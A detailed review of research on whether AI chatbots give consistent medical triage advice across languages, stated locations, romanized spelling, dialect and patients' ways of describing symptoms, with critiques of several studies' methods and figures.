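Who is harmed depends on what the right advice is, and no clinician in either country gave it. Suppose the patient should go to the ER if she is in San Francisco but see a doctor if she is in Mumbai. Then a Hindi speaker in Mumbai gets good advice, but a Hindi speaker in San Francisco gets bad advice every time unless she mentions where she is. An English speaker in San Francisco also gets bad advice most of the time.

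If the patient should go to the ER in both cities, the Hindi speaker in Mumbai is harmed just as much, and the English speaker there gets worse advice by mentioning Mumbai. If an appointment is enough in both, the Hindi speaker in San Francisco is better off not mentioning her location, because mentioning it will probably lead to an unnecessary ER visit and a large bill.

Wong's view of the case has shifted. The language paper calls the symptoms ambiguous and accepts that a patient in Tokyo should get advice that fits Japanese healthcare. The income paper says the symptoms call for urgent evaluation in every patient. These views are compatible if a Japanese clinic can examine and scan the patient the next day. But "doctor's appointment" could mean the next day or a month later, and the language paper doesn't report how soon the model wanted each patient seen. In the sex and age experiment,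 many replies that chose an appointment also called for urgent or prompt assessment, so the ER rates may exaggerate the practical difference.

Supporters of consistency can point to the patients in the US, whose advice changed with their language even though their country didn't. Supporters of adaptation can reply that the model also changed its advice for Mumbai when told the patient was there, and that its mistake was guessing the location. But this defence works only if Indian doctors would also advise an appointment. Wong attributes the 0% in Hindi to "conservative triage" in India but cites no evidence that Indian doctors would handle this patient that way, so the model may be applying a stereotype of Indian medicine.

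### Stating or asking for the location

Wong proposes that developers state the patient's country in the model's instructions and tell it to use that country's norms. If they don't know the country, the chatbot should ask. Wang and Suresh recommend much the same for questions about public services, and add that a chatbot that answers before it knows the country should say which one it is assuming. They also warn that frequent questions from the chatbot burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

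Asking for the location is clearly worthwhile, since it determines which phone number and type of clinic to give. But the US results show that it isn't enough to make the urgency consistent. Naming a country doesn't guarantee local facts either. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the prompt, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were answers that apply to the US.

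Developers could also tell the model how to judge urgency. In the income experiment, Wong instructed the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address and to base urgency on "the worst plausible cause". When patients described their circumstances, the gap between Gemini's highest and lowest ER rates fell from 50 points to 17, and Claude's fell from 37 to 0. When patients gave only a ZIP code, Gemini's gap between poor and rich areas fell from 11.4 points to 5.8, although it widened in one of the six pairs of areas. A similar instruction might help across languages, but Wong hasn't tested that.

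### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to test every language with every stated location. Six languages and three countries (the US, Japan and India) make 18 combinations, of which Wong tested eight. The missing ones include Hindi with Mumbai and Japanese with Tokyo, which would show whether the model defaults to those locations when none is stated.

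Researchers have used crossed designs like this outside medicine. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies the prompt's language separately from a sentence stating the user's country, such as "I am from India". *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crosses four societies with four languages.

A triage version would also need many cases, from harmless to life-threatening, so that researchers could measure sensitivity as well as the threshold. The possible results would mean different things:

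| What changes the advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the stated country, and in the direction local doctors recommend | The model adapts to local medicine |
| Only the stated country, but not in that direction | The model applies a stereotype |
| The language, with lower sensitivity | The model understands or reasons less well in that language |
| The language, with equal sensitivity but a different threshold | The language itself changes the standard |

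Running the model for this test would be cheap. A hundred cases in six languages, with one of six countries or no country stated and ten runs of each version, would take 42,000 short requests. The clinicians would cost much more. Three from each of the six countries would judge every case, making 1,800 judgments in total about how soon a patient in their own country should be seen and where. Their judgments would apply whatever language the patient used, so the correct answer for a patient in Mumbai would be the same whether she wrote in Hindi or English.

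Doctors in the same country don't always agree. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of Japanese physicians judged whether a chatbot's answers met certain criteria, and they agreed on about 76% of 911 judgments before discussing them. A model that disagrees with one Indian doctor may be as close to Indian practice as another Indian doctor is, so a study comparing the model with Indian doctors would have to measure how much those doctors disagree with each other.

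## Romanized spelling and mixed-language messages

A Hindi sentence can be written in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, or in Latin letters. Only the spelling differs between these two versions, whereas a Hindi message and an English one differ in language and perhaps in the country they suggest. If the triage advice changes with the spelling, there is no medical reason for the change and probably no cultural one.

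### Why people type this way

Many Hindi speakers spell their language by ear in Latin letters when they type on a phone. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to character limits, convenience and the ease of typing by sound. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) describes romanized text as the practical way millions of Indians use digital services.

English words appear in mixed-language messages because they are often the everyday words. For *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Dey and colleagues (2026) collected 4,161 questions from women in informal settlements in Mumbai. About 62% were Hindi in Latin letters, often with English loanwords such as "periods" and "pregnancy", and 38% mixed the two languages more thoroughly within a sentence.

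Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling. In one of the Mumbai questions, "Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai", the sender asks why her period comes early, spelling "date" as *det* and "period" as *piryat*. In the messages used for *Script Gap*, the word for vaccine is spelled both *tika* and *teka*, and one parent reported that a baby had "goindice", meaning jaundice, which can be dangerous in a newborn.

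### The Script Gap study

*Script Gap* is the main study of how romanized spelling affects triage. It uses 3,156 WhatsApp messages about maternal and newborn care that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to an Indian nonprofit. The messages are in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. The senders romanized 83% of the Hindi messages, 73% of the Telugu and 64% of the Punjabi, but fewer than half of those in Kannada, Nepali and Marathi.

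The models had to choose one of three labels:

- Emergency: the message describes, or could plausibly describe, something that needs urgent care.
- Non-emergency: the concern clearly doesn't need urgent care, such as a question about diet.
- Insufficient information: the message is too vague to tell.

People also find such messages hard to label. At Noora Health, an Indian nonprofit with a similar WhatsApp service, two clinicians independently sorted 769 messages into emergencies and non-emergencies. They agreed on 83% of them, a score of 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*). A third label for vague messages probably makes agreement harder.

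*Script Gap* now uses human labels as its correct answers, but its first version, from December 2025, used a vote of three language models, which also saw the medical staff's reply. When the team checked that vote against 300 messages labelled by people, the vote had correctly identified 86.8% of the emergencies but only 46.7% of the messages with insufficient information. All three models were also among those being tested, so their answers were scored partly against their own votes.

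The table shows how much lower each model's F1 score was on messages in Latin script than in native script. F1 combines precision (the share of messages given a label that should have it) and recall (the share of messages that should have a label that get it). The first two columns use human labels, and the other three use the older labels, which models chose by vote.

| Points lost in Latin script | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (old labels) | Llama 4 Maverick (old labels) | DeepSeek V3 (old labels) |
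|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Punjabi | 8.2 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Telugu | 8.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| Nepali | 8.9 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Marathi | 3.7 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 9.7 | 16.4 |
| Kannada | 2.8 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 8.9 | 23.8 |

Every model did worse on romanized messages in every language, though the drop was usually smallest in Hindi. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, since GPT-4o's loss in Marathi was 16.1 points in the paper's first version and 3.7 in the current one. Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages, also did worst on romanized text. All of these models now have successors, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the newer models.

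### Which mistakes the models make

A confusion table of the models' wrong labels shows less one-sided results than the scores suggest. The models tend to label romanized messages "insufficient information". In the first version, the five best models wrongly gave that label to 20% of romanized messages and 11% of those in native script. For example, when GPT-4o was asked in romanized Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, it correctly described this as a general question with no symptoms, but then labelled it too vague to triage.

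The more dangerous mistake is to classify an emergency as a non-emergency. With human labels, this happened to 21.2% of emergencies in native script and 15.3% of romanized ones. The first version had reported slightly more missed emergencies in Latin script (7.7%, against 6.5% in native script), so the choice of labels can change both the error rates and which script has the higher one.

Part of the reversal may come from the mix of languages. Kannada and Marathi made up nearly half of the native-script messages but only about a fifth of the romanized ones, and GPT-4o was bad at spotting emergencies in both languages. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also did better in Latin script within each of those two languages. In Marathi, it caught 52.4% of emergencies in Latin script and 38.6% in native script.

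An "insufficient information" label does little harm if the chatbot asks a follow-up question or a nurse reads the message within minutes. But if the message joins a slow queue, the label could delay care as much as "non-emergency" would.

### The same message in both scripts

The WhatsApp comparison is weak because different people wrote the native and romanized messages, and those who use Latin letters may also write shorter or vaguer questions. To deal with this, the team built a parallel set from 453 of OpenAI's HealthBench prompts, with the same content in both scripts. The labels are emergent, conditionally emergent (an emergency only if some further fact is true) and non-emergent.

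Matched messages make it possible to measure the flip rate, the share of pairs whose label changes with the script. The flip rate shows changes that an average score would hide. But not every flip makes the answer worse, since the romanized version sometimes gets the right label. The flip rate also needs to be compared with the noise floor.

In one pair where the model's label changed with the script, a patient has stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model correctly labelled the Devanagari version emergent. Its response to the romanized version identified the surgery, pain and fever, and included a statement that complications need immediate care, but the label was "conditionally emergent" because the message didn't specify how severe the symptoms were.

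That is a triage error rather than a comprehension error. To separate the two, the researchers had another model ignore the label and judge whether each explanation captured the core of the patient's message. They kept only the pairs in which the explanations for both versions passed this check. The percentages in the second column are based on the assumption that the team tested all 453 prompts in every language.

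| Language | Pairs understood in both scripts | F1, native script | F1, Latin script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 (80%) | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 (72%) | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 263 (58%) | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 257 (57%) | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 174 (38%) | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
| Kannada | 145 (32%) | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |
| All | 1,527 (56%) | 74.8 | 70.9 | −3.8 |

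A penalty of 3.8 points remains even when the model seems to have understood the patient, and it comes mostly from Kannada, Marathi and Nepali. In Telugu and Kannada, the model misunderstood at least one version of most pairs, but it triaged the remaining Telugu pairs about equally well in both versions.

The first version of *Script Gap* concluded that the failure is in the decision rather than in understanding the message. That conclusion looks too strong for Telugu and Kannada, where more than 60% of the pairs dropped out. The 3.8 points may also include some misreadings that the judging model missed, since it agreed with human checkers on 95% of a small Hindi sample but only 75% of a Nepali one.

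### Why spelling makes a difference

One common explanation is that models cut unfamiliar spellings into meaningless tokens (word fragments). *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) gives the example of *chhati me dard* (chest pain), in which the word for chest splits into "ch", "hat" and "i". Without extra help, the models in that study found only 4.8% of the medical terms in such Hindi–English phrases.

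Fragmentation can't fully explain why models do worse on romanized text, because native scripts often split into even more tokens. For Llama 3.1, *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) counted 1.25 tokens per character in Bangla script and 0.40 in romanized Bangla. The number of tokens seems to matter less than how often that sequence of tokens appeared in the training data.

*Script Gap* tests this idea with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token is. Entropy in bits is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to each possible next token *i*. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average was 3.6 bits in native script and 5.6 in Latin script. Two extra bits is like choosing among four times as many equally likely options. The increase fits the idea that romanized spelling is hard to predict, but entropy was also high for English messages, at 4.9 bits, and the models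 triaged those well. The comparison is also rough because tokens in different scripts carry different amounts of text.

If spelling is the problem, converting romanized messages back to their native script, called script normalization, should help. When GPT-4o did this, its F1 rose from 75.3 to 80.1, close to the 81.3 it scored on messages originally written in native script. With the same conversions, Llama 4 closed about three quarters of the gap between its romanized and native-script scores. Translating the messages into English helped both models less. These results use the older labels.

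The quality of the conversion matters. *5-Dialects-BN* used fixed letter-by-letter rules to turn romanized Bangla dialects back into Bangla script and recovered almost none of the loss. The rules restored the exact original text in only 2–14% of cases. The paper concludes that romanizing destroys information. This is true for fixed rules, but a language model can often guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence, as human readers do.

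### Selective routing

The obvious next step is to normalize every message before triage. *Script Gap* tested this with a "script-aware" prompt, and it went badly for GPT-4o. What worked better was using that prompt only on uncertain cases:

1. The model triages the message with the ordinary prompt.
2. The system estimates how uncertain the model is about its label.
3. If the model is confident, the label stands.
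4. If it is uncertain, the message goes through the script-aware prompt, and the new label is used instead.

The table gives the percentage of romanized emergencies that each model caught.

| Language | GPT-4o: ordinary prompt | GPT-4o: script-aware for all | GPT-4o: selective | Qwen3-80B: ordinary prompt | Qwen3-80B: script-aware for all | Qwen3-80B: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 70.1 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
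| Punjabi | 67.2 | 52.2 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 76.1 |
| Telugu | 58.3 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| Nepali | 65.9 | 56.1 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Marathi | 52.4 | 54.0 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Kannada | 61.2 | 40.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 74.6 |

Normalizing everything lowered GPT-4o's emergency recall, the share of emergencies it caught, in five of the six languages. The F1 score would not have shown this. In Kannada, F1 rose from 75.0 to 76.2 while recall fell from 61.2% to 40.3%. Recall also fell for native-script messages in five languages, so the longer prompt probably made GPT-4o less likely to label a message an emergency, whatever the script.

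Selective routing caught more emergencies in every language for both models. It sent 24% of messages through the second prompt for GPT-4o and 16% for Qwen3, so it took less computation than normalizing everything. Some of the gains are based on few messages. The Nepali percentages imply about 41 romanized emergencies, so GPT-4o's improvement of nearly 10 points in Nepali means it caught four more.

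With selective routing, GPT-4o still missed 24% to 38% of romanized emergencies. Routing also improved the results for native script, so better triage is not always more consistent. In Punjabi, GPT-4o's F1 gap between the scripts shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

### Would romanization cause two million extra errors?

*Script Gap* estimates that the gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at the partner nonprofit. The calculation is 41 million people × 56% of messages romanized × an 8.5-point penalty, which comes to about 1.95 million. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous:

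- The 41 million are all the caregivers and patients the nonprofit's programmes have reached since 2014. The estimate treats each of them as sending one message to an AI triage system.
- The 56% comes from a sample chosen to cover all the languages, so it may not match the nonprofit's real traffic.
- The 8.5 points are a difference in F1, not in the share of messages mislabelled. By that more direct measure, the gap was about 6.7 points for GPT-4o and 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would give 1.5 to 1.8 million errors.
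- No nurse corrects anything.

The errors also aren't all missed emergencies. Many would be routine questions about diet or vaccines that the model called too vague.

A monthly figure is probably more useful. Jagga and colleagues report that Noora Health receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month. At the same percentages, the script gap would add about 2,400 errors a month before any nurse stepped in. That is a serious problem for one service, but at that rate the total would take about 70 years to reach two million.

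### Messages that mix two languages

Models can perform better on romanized messages that include some English. In the first version of *Script Gap*, the five best models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on romanized messages that included English and 70.4 on those that didn't. A sentence like "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby isn't moving) contains at least one word, "move", whose spelling the model handles well.

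Das and colleagues tested 19 models on seven non-medical tasks, making the language mixture heavier by replacing more of the English words with romanized Indian ones. Accuracy usually fell as the mixing became heavier. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the heaviest level. This appears to contradict the other study, but heavier mixing here meant less English, so both studies suggest that models do better when more of the English remains.

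The spelling in a test may matter as much as the mixing of languages. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, turned general-knowledge questions into mixed-language versions and found that performance dropped by about 11% on average. They saw no clear difference between native and Latin script for four Indian languages, but GPT-5.2 romanized the text, and its spelling is likely to be much more regular than a worried parent's. Latin letters themselves may not be the problem, since *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites work in which deliberately romanized text matched native script on a range of tasks.

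Very little of the recent research on mixed language concerns triage, even when the subject is medical. Dey and colleagues asked models to sort the Mumbai questions by topic, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.784 out of 1. The models usually found the broad topic but had trouble with euphemisms and slang. *U-MIRAGE* (Faheem, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) tests medical question answering in Urdu and Roman Urdu. *DASHA* (2026) extracts medical conditions from recorded Hindi–English conversations between doctors and patients. None of these studies measures whether a model would tell the patient to go to hospital.

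Two Indian systems triage such messages. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, tested theirs on 150 questions written from expert-made patient profiles. It identified 86.7% of the cases needing urgent care in English, 88.0% in Hindi and 87.0% in Assamese. These results are encouraging, but the test included only 90 urgent cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap between languages. It also didn't compare scripts. The emergency replies were available only in English at that stage, so a Hindi speaker whose case was correctly flagged as urgent might not have been able to read the reply.

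Noora Health's system translates a patient's message, then uses a language model to identify symptoms from a list of 184, helped by 745 examples of how patients phrase them. Fixed rules written by clinicians then determine whether those symptoms are an emergency. An odd spelling can still cause the model to miss a symptom, but messages in different scripts get the same decision if the model extracts the same symptoms and context from them.

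On 427 test messages, the new system caught 81.0% of emergencies, compared with 56.5% for the old one. Most of that gain came from the rules, since a model with the rules in its prompt caught 83.7%, which isn't significantly different from the new system's result. Jagga and colleagues found no significant differences between the two rule-based versions in any language, but the groups were small. The researchers also didn't compare romanized messages with native-script ones.

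Nearly all of this evidence comes from India. Jagga and colleagues cite TRIM-AI, a 2023 system that triages mixed-language text messages from pregnant women in Kenya. Results for Hindi may not hold for Swahili mixed with English, or for romanized Arabic, in which people often use numerals for sounds that have no Latin letter.

### What each position can make of it

Supporters of consistency have an especially clear case against spelling penalties. The triage label can change even when the patient, illness, country and words are the same, and no national guideline makes a fever after surgery less urgent because the patient typed it in Latin letters.

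Supporters of adaptation have no reason to defend the penalty either. Romanized spelling may suggest a patient's age or schooling, but only weakly, and a chatbot shouldn't use such a weak hint to decide how soon someone needs care. Supporters can fairly say, however, that fixing the problem takes local knowledge. Somebody at Noora Health had to know that *jhatkay* can mean a seizure. The rules that raised recall so much came from the organisation's clinicians and reflect its protocol. Jagga and colleagues report that without those rules, the model fell back on reasoning shaped by its training data.

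Both positions can therefore support the same design, in which local clinicians decide what counts as an emergency and the system applies that standard however the patient spells her message. They may still differ over which script and style the reply should use. A chatbot that answers romanized Hindi in formal Devanagari gives consistent advice, but the patient might find a reply written like her own message easier to read.

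## Dialect, slang and the patient's own way of telling it

Two people with the same illness rarely describe it in the same words, even in the same language. One writes "chest pain since 9 a.m., spreading to left arm" and the other writes "omg my chest is killing me and my arm feels weird". If they are equally ill, they should get the same advice. But a chatbot gets most of its evidence from the patient's words, so it can't ignore how the patient phrases them.

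### When the wording is a symptom

How a patient describes a problem sometimes reveals a lot about how ill they are, although romanized spelling reveals almost nothing. A stroke can damage the ability to write as well as to speak, so a garbled message may itself be a symptom. Someone with very low blood sugar may ramble. "I think I maybe passed out" expresses real doubt about whether the patient lost consciousness, which matters for triage.

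Odd wording and typos are informative only if they are unusual for that person. If somebody who wrote fluently an hour ago is now making typos, that is a good reason to ask whether they can lift both arms. A chatbot that sees only one message can't tell whether the typos are new, so asking is usually better than guessing. Sending everyone who misspells words to hospital would overtriage people with limited English.

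So the wording should change the advice only because of what it reveals about the illness. Researchers have mostly tested whether the advice stays the same when they change the wording in ways that should reveal nothing about the illness.

### Typos, capital letters and "wow"

The best-known test is *The Medium is the Message*, which Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues presented in June 2025. They altered each of 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 medical posts from Reddit in nine ways. Four models, all now well out of date, replied to every version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. A small Llama model then recorded whether each reply recommended managing at home, visiting a clinician, or having a test or other resource.

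The team also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the variation between runs. The figures below are percentage points above that baseline for advice on managing at home, averaged over the models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Newly told to manage at home | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
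| Uncertain language ("maybe", "kind of") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is also the hardest to interpret. "Really bad pain" doesn't mean quite the same as "bad pain", so some of those changes in advice may be reasonable. Lower-case letters are a clearer test because they carry no medical meaning, and they produced about twice as many wrong recommendations to stay home as hedging words did.

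Overall accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the models made fewer mistakes in the other direction. When messages contained extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

The share of patients told to manage at home rose by about 5 points, and about 4 points were mistakes. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the models made 7 to 9 percent more suggestions to self-manage, but that range covers changes in either direction.

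The researchers' results don't support the claim, made in their paper and by MIT News, that the problem is worse in conversation. In a separate test on diagnosis, altering the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient.

### Whether clinicians are affected too

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), follow-up work by the same group, tested whether the same changes altered the decisions of 36 US medical students. It did not measure whether those decisions were right. MIT News cited the study for a broader claim, that the changes "don't affect the accuracy of human clinicians".

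Three students judged each of 800 texts. By the team's measure, their decisions were more stable than the models' when a message became more colourful or uncertain or the patient's gender changed. But the students' decisions changed greatly when GPT-4 rewrote a case as a doctor-patient dialogue or a summary of one. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer tests and other resources, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The AI-written versions may have left out important facts, in which case the students were right to respond differently. So clinicians are affected by some changes in presentation, though perhaps not by tone.

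Even the finding about tone is shaky, because the team measured stability with mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. This measure can't be high for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, because there is almost nothing to predict. These models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always ordered tests.

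Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2% of patients and never changes its answer. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it for 40% of patients and changes one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, is less consistent but scores much higher, at 0.51 bits. The share of answers that changed, which the team used for the dialogues and summaries, would be a fairer measure.

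The study is also biased in the other direction. No student saw two versions of the same case, so a change in the students' answers between versions could just be a difference between two students. Agreement among the students was already only fair.

### One case of dementia in three voices

Patients differ in more than tone. They mention money, family and fears, and use comparisons that no textbook would. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested whole retellings of this kind. They used a Gemini model to retell 1,000 US medical exam cases in three voices:

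- A clinical voice, in the third person.
- A socioeconomic voice, in which the patient talks about money and work.
- A cultural voice, in which the patient talks about family and tradition and uses metaphors for bodily feelings.

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and irritable over eight months. He mismanages money, struggles to find words and has accused a customer of using black magic on the shop. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which often changes behaviour and language before memory. The main wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

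In the version written in a clinical voice, the patient "denies" hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the version written in a cultural voice, he says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

That can't be the whole explanation. In the socioeconomic voice, the shopkeeper says "I ain't seeing things" and mentions no phantoms or spirits. 8 of 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia, even though that version ends with the full text of the original exam question.

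The clinical version may have been easier, since its wording already includes some of the diagnosis. The original question describes a man who is rude to customers, forgets things and has trouble with his finances. The clinical retelling calls the rudeness "social disinhibition" and the money trouble "executive dysfunction", both typical terms for frontotemporal dementia. It also leaves out the forgetfulness, a symptom that makes other dementias more plausible.

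### Does the voice itself cause the errors?

Across all 1,000 cases, 12 open models averaged 63.5% correct in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, they made 26% more errors in the two patient voices than in the clinical one. Every model did worse in both patient voices, and the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models.

The retellings differed in more than voice. The patient versions were more than twice as long, usually added some medical detail and often left out the exact age. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the roughly 9.6-point gap between the clinical voice and the other two.

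| Possible cause | Cases used for the check | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter half / longer half | 9.4 / 9.8 |
| Added medical details | At most one relevant addition per patient version | 9.4 |
| Unstated age | Exact age given in both patient versions | 8.5 |
| Added details and unstated age together | Both conditions above | 6.5 |
| Missing facts | Full original question included (socioeconomic voice only) | 6.8 |
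| Memorized exam questions | Public test set / training set | 9.0 / 9.7 |

The gap remains in all of these checks, though the strictest, which covers only 106 questions, reduces it by about a third. Three physicians also reviewed 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts.

Singh and colleagues avoid attributing the difference in scores to voice alone. They generated the patient versions with much more randomness than the clinical ones, and wrote them in the first person. They didn't include the obvious control, a plain retelling with the same randomness and length. Scoring the models on the original exam wording would also show whether the patient voices lowered scores or the clinical voice raised them.

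The voices are artificial. In the shopkeeper's cultural version, the names of things hide "like shy birds in a thicket", and few patients talk like that. The physicians rated the cultural voice least realistic, at 4.19 out of 5. The models were also fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and they chose diagnoses from a list rather than giving triage advice. The study is good evidence that small models are sensitive to how patients tell their stories, but weak evidence of how much worse a leading chatbot would do with a real patient who talks differently.

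### Telling the model to ignore the voice, or rewriting the account

The obvious fix is to tell the model to ignore the patient's style and focus on the clinical facts. Singh and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on the 11 models that could follow all the instructions.

| Method | Correct, clinical voice | Correct, patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
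| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Reason step by step and ignore the style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction narrowed the gap slightly, but only by making the clinical answers worse. A likely reason is that the model still processes every word of the patient's story. It may also be unable to identify which words are misleading it.

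In rewriting, the model first turns the patient's account into a short clinical vignette, keeping symptoms, numbers and history but dropping money worries, emotions and metaphors. It then answers from the vignette without seeing the original. Rewriting halved the gap, and for the cultural version of the shopkeeper's case, the number of models choosing Pick's disease rose from 2 to 8.

But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers for patients. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in the patient voices as much as rewriting did, so a patient who wants the right diagnosis has no reason to prefer rewriting. The gap stayed large with step-by-step reasoning only because it helped the clinical voice too. Extracting the facts into a form is worse, because it narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy for everyone. Combining rewriting with step-by-step reasoning might help more, but the team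 didn't test that.

Rewriting also introduces false facts. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% stated an exact age that the patient hadn't given, and that age was typically about eight years off. An invented vital sign, lab value or dose appeared in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones. Phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were common even when the patient hadn't mentioned allergies. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

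Such invented details could do more harm in triage than in an exam, because a made-up normal blood pressure could get a patient sent home. The rewrites also lost real facts. They kept 96% of the facts in the clinical versions but only 81–84% of those in the patient versions.

Some of what the rewriting prompt is designed to discard is useful for triage. The shopkeeper's son noticed the change and brought him in, and relatives often notice this kind of dementia before the patient does. In the socioeconomic version, the shopkeeper delayed because one copay takes a week's profit, so he may not go to a follow-up appointment. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original account visible to the clinician and allowing only values that appear in it. A triage system should probably do both, and also keep any detail that affects whether the patient can get care.

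### Models that "correct" African American English

A dialect's grammar can convey clinical information. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means that the pain comes regularly, while "my chest hurting" can describe pain right now. A model that treats both as sloppy versions of "my chest hurts" misses a distinction that matters for urgency. A model therefore has to understand the dialect to give its speakers the same advice as other patients.

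Models seem to treat this dialect as something to fix. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 real tweets and their translations into standard American English. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". By one measure of how natural a continuation is for the model, all six favoured standard English even after text in the dialect. The preference was strongest for sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody", which use two negatives to express one.

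Patients use the same construction to rule out symptoms, as in "I don't have no fever". A model's preference for standard English doesn't prove that it would misread that sentence, but this would be easy to check.

Another result is closer to triage because the models had to judge the content, labelling each tweet positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of tweets got a different label when translated into standard English, even after the researchers excluded tweets whose original label changed after translation back into the dialect.

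The paper also tests a fix called activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs and needs no retraining. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on matched texts in both dialects and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at each layer.
2. Average the difference between the two dialects and scale it to length 1. This gives a "dialect direction" *v* for each layer.
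3. Find the four layers that most affect the preference, by corrupting the dialect words and seeing which layers restore it when repaired.
4. In those layers, replace the state *h* with *h* + *βwv*, where *w* is the layer's share of the effect and *β* is the overall strength.

Before steering, the models chose the dialect continuation after dialect text 30–44% of the time. Steering raised this to 50–66%, usually with little effect on their standard English. Agreement between the sentiment labels also rose, from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1 70B, but many posts' labels still depended on the dialect. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a clinic could use it on an open model but not on ChatGPT.

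### Where the preference may come from

Reward models may be part of the cause. They score possible replies during training so that a chatbot learns to produce the kind people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them. When the researchers translated both prompts and replies into African American English, the models picked the reply people preferred 4 percentage points less often on average. The models also scored standard English replies higher when the prompt was in the dialect, so a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to answer in standard English.

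In one medical example, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results. When the replies were in standard English, a reward model scored the one that recommended a professional above the one that cheerfully offered to read the results. It reversed that ranking when the same replies were in the dialect.

However, the translations came from fixed rules, which in that example turned "upload" into "uploat". Odd spellings may have lowered the reward models' scores more than the dialect did. On text that people had written or translated, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher and nine scored the dialect higher. The evidence that reward models penalize real African American English is therefore mixed.

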